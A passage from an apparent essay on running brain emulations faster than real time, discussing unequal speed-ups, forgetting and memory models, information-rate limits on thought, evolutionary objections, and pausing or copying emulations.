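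An emulation could therefore end up with unequal speeds without anyone choosing them. If its developers get the signalling right but leave out lasting changes to synapses, signalling runs at k and learning runs at zero. Dalrymple's uploads, which could not form memories, would have been an example. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

### Senses that match the outside world

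Eyes, ears and muscles have to run at the speed of whatever they connect to. In a simulated room running at k = 1,000, they can run at the same speed as the rest of the brain, so one speed-up is enough. Using a second one becomes more attractive if the emulation has to watch a real laboratory or talk to people live. Its developers might then run hearing and vision at k = 1 and reasoning at k = 1,000.

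Speech would arrive at its normal pitch, and the emulation could again tell where a voice was coming from. But if someone spoke at 160 words a minute, the reasoning part would get a new word only about every six subjective minutes. People move their eyes about three times a second, so new glances would arrive more than five subjective minutes apart.

Signals also travel from the rest of the brain back to the senses. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how the brain signals each eye movement to its sensory circuits so that perception can allow for it. Suppose this signal normally lasts 50 milliseconds. If the part that sends it ran a thousand times faster, the signal would last 50 microseconds, and a visual neuron running at ordinary speed would barely respond to it. The emulation might then see the room jump whenever it moved its eyes.

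### Forgetting on a fast clock

Some programmers have objected that a brain at k = 1,000 would forget everything almost at once, because its memories would also fade a thousand times faster. This is true when measured by an outside clock. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later.

| Time since learning | Relearning time saved | Outside time at k = 1,000 |
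|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 day | 34% | 86 seconds |
| 31 days | 21% | 45 minutes |

By its own clock, however, the emulation forgets no faster than anyone else. A person who learns something and uses it a subjective hour later has forgotten just as much at k = 1,000 as at k = 1. The emulation forgets more when it has to wait for something outside the simulation, because at k = 1,000 a day's wait lasts 1,000 subjective days, or almost three years. An emulated biologist who started a cell culture on Monday would come to Tuesday's results like someone returning to the project after that long away.

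One remedy would be to slow forgetting by a factor of 1,000 relative to everything else, so that memories last as long by the outside clock as they do now. A simple model shows the side effect. Let M be the number of memories the brain holds, a the number it gains per subjective day, and τ the average number of subjective days a memory lasts. Then, with s for subjective time,

dM/ds = a − M/τ

and M levels off at a × τ. Making τ a thousand times longer means that the brain ends up holding a thousand times as many memories.

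A sped-up brain might have room for the extra memories. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the brain's synapses could hold at most about 50 terabytes. They calculate that a person who absorbed information at the human limit for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which is less than one ten-thousandth of that capacity. But they point out that the brain may store information very inefficiently, using many synapses for each fact. If an ordinary lifetime already takes up most of the synapses, a brain that kept a thousand times as much would run out of space. Even with enough space, it would have to find each memory among a thousand times as many others, many of them similar.

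The idea looks more promising for memories that last only seconds. People doing long sums in their heads lose track of intermediate results. If reasoning ran ten times faster while these memories faded at the old rate, a person could perhaps take ten times as many steps before forgetting the result of the first. This would make the person better at thinking as well as faster, which a uniform speed-up cannot do.

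Whether it would work depends on whether such memories fade with time or are lost to interference from other material. In a 1959 experiment, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson showed people groups of three consonants and made them count backwards after each one. After 18 seconds, people remembered only about a tenth of the groups, which fading could explain. But in 1962 Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood found that people forgot hardly anything on their first trial, and forgot more on later trials as earlier letters began to interfere with later ones. If interference causes most of the forgetting, reasoning ten times faster would produce interfering material ten times faster, and the person would get little further through the sum. Writing down the intermediate results would be safer.

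### If only reasoning were faster

Suppose an emulated researcher spends six hours of each day reasoning; four recalling and reading; six eating, moving about and resting; and eight sleeping. These shares are assumptions, but they are enough to apply Amdahl's law to a single mind.

| What runs at k = 1,000 | Time for one day's activities | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 18 hours | 1.3 |
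| Reasoning, recall and reading | 14 hours | 1.7 |
| Everything except sleep | 8 hours | 3.0 |
| Everything | 86 seconds | 1,000 |

An emulation that reasons a thousand times faster but does everything else at ordinary speed gets through its day only a third faster. Its developers would have to speed up its other functions one by one, and the overall speed-up could not exceed a factor of three while sleep still took eight hours.

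The researcher could instead keep the old timetable and do 6,000 hours of reasoning in its six hours, about three years of full-time work. But if a lasting change to a synapse still takes an hour, the researcher would do another 1,000 hours of thinking before storing the first conclusion in long-term memory. The researcher would be like a patient with severe amnesia, who can follow an argument but cannot remember its conclusion. Learning therefore has to speed up about as much as reasoning, and so does sleep if it helps the brain retain what it has learned.

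### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's main result seems at first to favour speeding up reasoning alone. They tried to measure how much information a person's behaviour conveys each second, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

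People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers do not explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One champion took in the cube's arrangement, 65 bits of information, in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second. By contrast, the colour-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory information to behaviour at about 100 million to one.

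"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" distinguishes an "outer" brain, which handles sensory input and the details of movement in parallel, from an "inner" brain, which does one thing at a time. A guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. If the inner brain is the slow part, speeding up only that part might seem enough. An inner brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10,000 bits a second, and the senses, at their normal speed, would still supply 100,000 times as much.

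The senses would supply enough information, but it would arrive late. The object-recognition task that Zheng and Meister list takes about half a second, which would be more than eight minutes for an inner brain running a thousand times faster than the outer one.

Nobody knows which neurons to accelerate, either. Zheng and Meister leave the cause of the limit open. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, so slow neurons don't explain it. One possibility they discuss is that brains first evolved to steer an animal along one path at a time, and that human thought inherited this restriction. They also note that parts of the cerebellum, a region best known for controlling movement, take part in thinking. An engineer who tried to speed up only reasoning would therefore have no clear way to choose the neurons.

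The number is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter most for research.

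Another difficulty, which Jiang raises, is that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches behaviour. Zheng and Meister think people overestimate this inner richness, just as they overestimate how much of a scene they see in detail. They also consider whether the brain might absorb far more information unconsciously, and cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but learning that most lines are roughly vertical takes only about two bits. So a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but the example does little to settle how much a person absorbs from years of working in a laboratory.

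Other estimates range from about 3 to 100 bits a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated 3 to 4 bits a second for the control of attention and choice. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 for reading. *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 or less for conscious awareness. All of these are still far below the rate at which the senses take in information. But a rate in bits does not measure the value of a thought, since choosing between two approaches to a proof takes only one bit and may determine what someone works on for the next ten years.

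A uniform speed-up raises the limit even if nobody knows what causes it. At k = 1,000, the same brain processes about 10,000 bits per outside second. A grandmaster running at that speed would still consider one line of play at a time, but could consider a thousand while an opponent at normal speed considered one.

### Parts that evolved together

Speeding up parts of the brain by different factors also loses the guarantee that a uniform speed-up provides, because it changes how the parts affect each other. The synapse in the earlier example recovered in sixteen signal intervals. If the neurons sending the signals ran ten times faster and the synapse did not, recovery would take 160 intervals. The synapse would be exhausted most of the time, and the faster region might have less influence on its neighbour.

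In a 2009 essay on human enhancement, Yudkowsky gave the general version of this objection. He argued that each part of the brain evolved in an environment made up largely of the other parts, so it works properly only while they behave roughly as they always have. Evolution tested the brain thoroughly, but only under the conditions our ancestors' brains met. One change outside those conditions might work, but each further change makes a failure more likely.

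His main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. People who have it often speak fluently and are unusually friendly to strangers, but many struggle with simple shapes and arithmetic. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes are largely spared. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that signals from the frontal lobes have more influence because competing signals are weaker. A region that sent its signals faster than the rest might gain influence similarly. However, people with the syndrome lack more than twenty genes, so the balance between regions may be only part of the explanation.

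Drugs provide closer evidence, because some of them change how long a chemical signal lasts. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, strengthen and prolong the signals by which neurons inhibit one another, and they impair the formation of new memories. Common antidepressants slow the removal of serotonin from synapses and alter people's emotional responses. These changes in timing are tiny compared with a factor of 1,000. Antidepressants also help many people, though, so altering one rate is not always harmful. Sleep loss impairs memory too, although it leaves the brain's wiring in place. Yet some patients can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery. The processes behind learning and mood may therefore be more sensitive to small changes than moment-to-moment thinking is, which would make any plan to adjust forgetting less likely to work.

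Mammal evolution suggests that timing in the brain matters a great deal. Jiang reports that the brain grew several thousandfold in volume as mammals evolved, while its main rhythms kept similar frequencies. Signals in a larger brain have farther to go, and a small number of thick, fast nerve fibres may make up for the distance. Keeping the rhythms steady was apparently worth the resources those fibres require. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested another reason for the steady rhythms: muscles contract at similar speeds in all mammals, and the brain has to match their timing. If that is the whole explanation, speeding up the muscles in a simulated body could remove the constraint, and the steady rhythms would be weaker evidence about the effects of changing speeds inside the brain.

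Yudkowsky's critics replied that bodies are more modular than he suggested. Surgeons can transplant a kidney even though bodies didn't evolve to accept one. The brain can also adapt to some foreign parts. Many deaf adults who receive a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically, learn over several months to understand its crude signals. But the implant replaces an input, and the rest of the brain keeps its own timing while it learns.

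Bostrom has proposed that if an enhancement would bring only benefits and could easily have arisen by mutation, we should ask why it has not already evolved. This test counts against modest changes to the relative speeds of the brain's parts. Mutations can alter how quickly a receptor or an enzyme works, so many such changes have probably already arisen and been subject to selection. The test doesn't count against running the whole brain a thousand times faster, because no mutation could make living cells do that. It is also weaker where our needs differ from those of our ancestors, who had no use for remembering the details of an experiment for decades.

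An emulation project could at least experiment by saving a copy, doubling the speed of one process and seeing what happened. Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, but at k = 1,000 a subjective decade takes less than four days. But the copy would be a person, who would have to live through whatever went wrong.

### Changing the speed of the whole mind

Several of these problems arise because a fast mind has to deal with a slow world. Operators can often avoid them by changing the speed of the entire mind and leaving its internal timing alone. The earlier derivation still works if k changes from moment to moment. Let s(t) be the subjective time that has passed by outside time t, so that k(t) = ds/dt. If y(t) = x(s(t)), then

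dy/dt = k(t) × F(y, u(s(t)))

and the brain passes through the same states as before, as long as its simulated body and surroundings change speed with it. Pausing is the case where k = 0.

Pausing an emulation prevents it from forgetting during a wait. If operators stop the biologist's emulation on Monday and restart it when Tuesday's results arrive, it remembers the experiment as well as if it had just set it up. This works because the computer can stop at any step and its stored numbers do not fade. To free the hardware for other work, the operators have to copy the brain's state elsewhere. This takes 16 seconds if each of the 20,000 graphics processors in the earlier estimate can write its 80 gigabytes to a disk at 5 gigabytes a second.

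Pausing is harder for a team. If one member pauses for a two-week experiment while the others continue at k = 1,000, the others will be 38 years older when that member returns. A team that wants to stay together must pause together or give its members other projects that stop and start at the same times.

Operators can also speed up only the parts of the day when the emulation doesn't need to interact with anyone outside. An emulation that works with ordinary people could run at k = 1 for its 16 waking hours and then sleep at k = 1,000. Its eight-hour night would take 29 seconds, so it would be awake for almost all of each outside day, about one and a half times as long as without the speed-up. Every part of the brain would still run at the same speed during sleep, so this avoids the risks of unequal factors.

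### Notes, recordings and slower copies

Notes help with ordinary forgetting over a long career, but pausing doesn't. People in a large Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute, according to the New York Times. An hour of typing each day at that speed produces about 1.1 million words in a year. At 250 words a minute, the emulation could reread them all in about 75 hours of its own time, or four and a half minutes of outside time at k = 1,000.

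Rereading notes cannot fully replace memory. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares words to entries in an index, whose contents the reader has to supply from experience. A short note is enough for someone who still remembers the project, but decades later the same person might no longer know what half the terms meant. Jiang makes a related point about skills such as playing the piano, which depend on practised coordination between brain and body. An emulated surgeon would have to keep practising on a simulated patient, because a written description would not preserve the skill.

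Recording incoming speech and playing it back faster would solve most of the problem with hearing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater's argument that listeners have to compress speech into larger chunks as it arrives because their memory of the sound is so brief. At k = 5, a four-second sentence heard live would seem to last 20 seconds, and the listener might forget the beginning before hearing the end. Playing a recording at five times the speed would avoid this.

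For vision, a program could watch the laboratory and send the emulation a written description of anything that changes. Zheng and Meister recommend a similar approach for blind people, since a spoken account of the objects and people in a room contains far less information than raw images. Speech and reading convey information at roughly similar rates, so at k = 1,000 an emulation could keep up with transcripts of about a thousand live conversations by attending to each in turn. But the program may leave out an odd detail that an experienced scientist would have noticed.

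Some jobs need an emulation running at ordinary speed, for example to supervise an experiment or negotiate with a supplier. Hanson expects emulations to run at many speeds depending on their work. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains his reasoning about cost. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson estimated from prices at the time that this happens between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

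On the graphics processors in the earlier estimate, memory determines the cost of an emulation at any speed up to about k = 5, so running it slower than that would save almost nothing. It would be cheaper to run each emulation at full speed and store it on disk between tasks, unless the emulation has to be present continuously.

A project could also pair a slow copy of a researcher in the laboratory with a fast copy that does the thinking. After one outside week, the slow copy would be a week older and the fast one, at k = 1,000, about 19 years older, so they would soon share little recent experience. To keep them closer, operators could make a new fast copy for each question, let it think for a subjective month (43 minutes of outside time), and have it write a report. The laboratory copy would get the answer within the hour but would have to learn the reasoning by reading, because nobody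 knows how to merge the memories of two brains that have developed separately.
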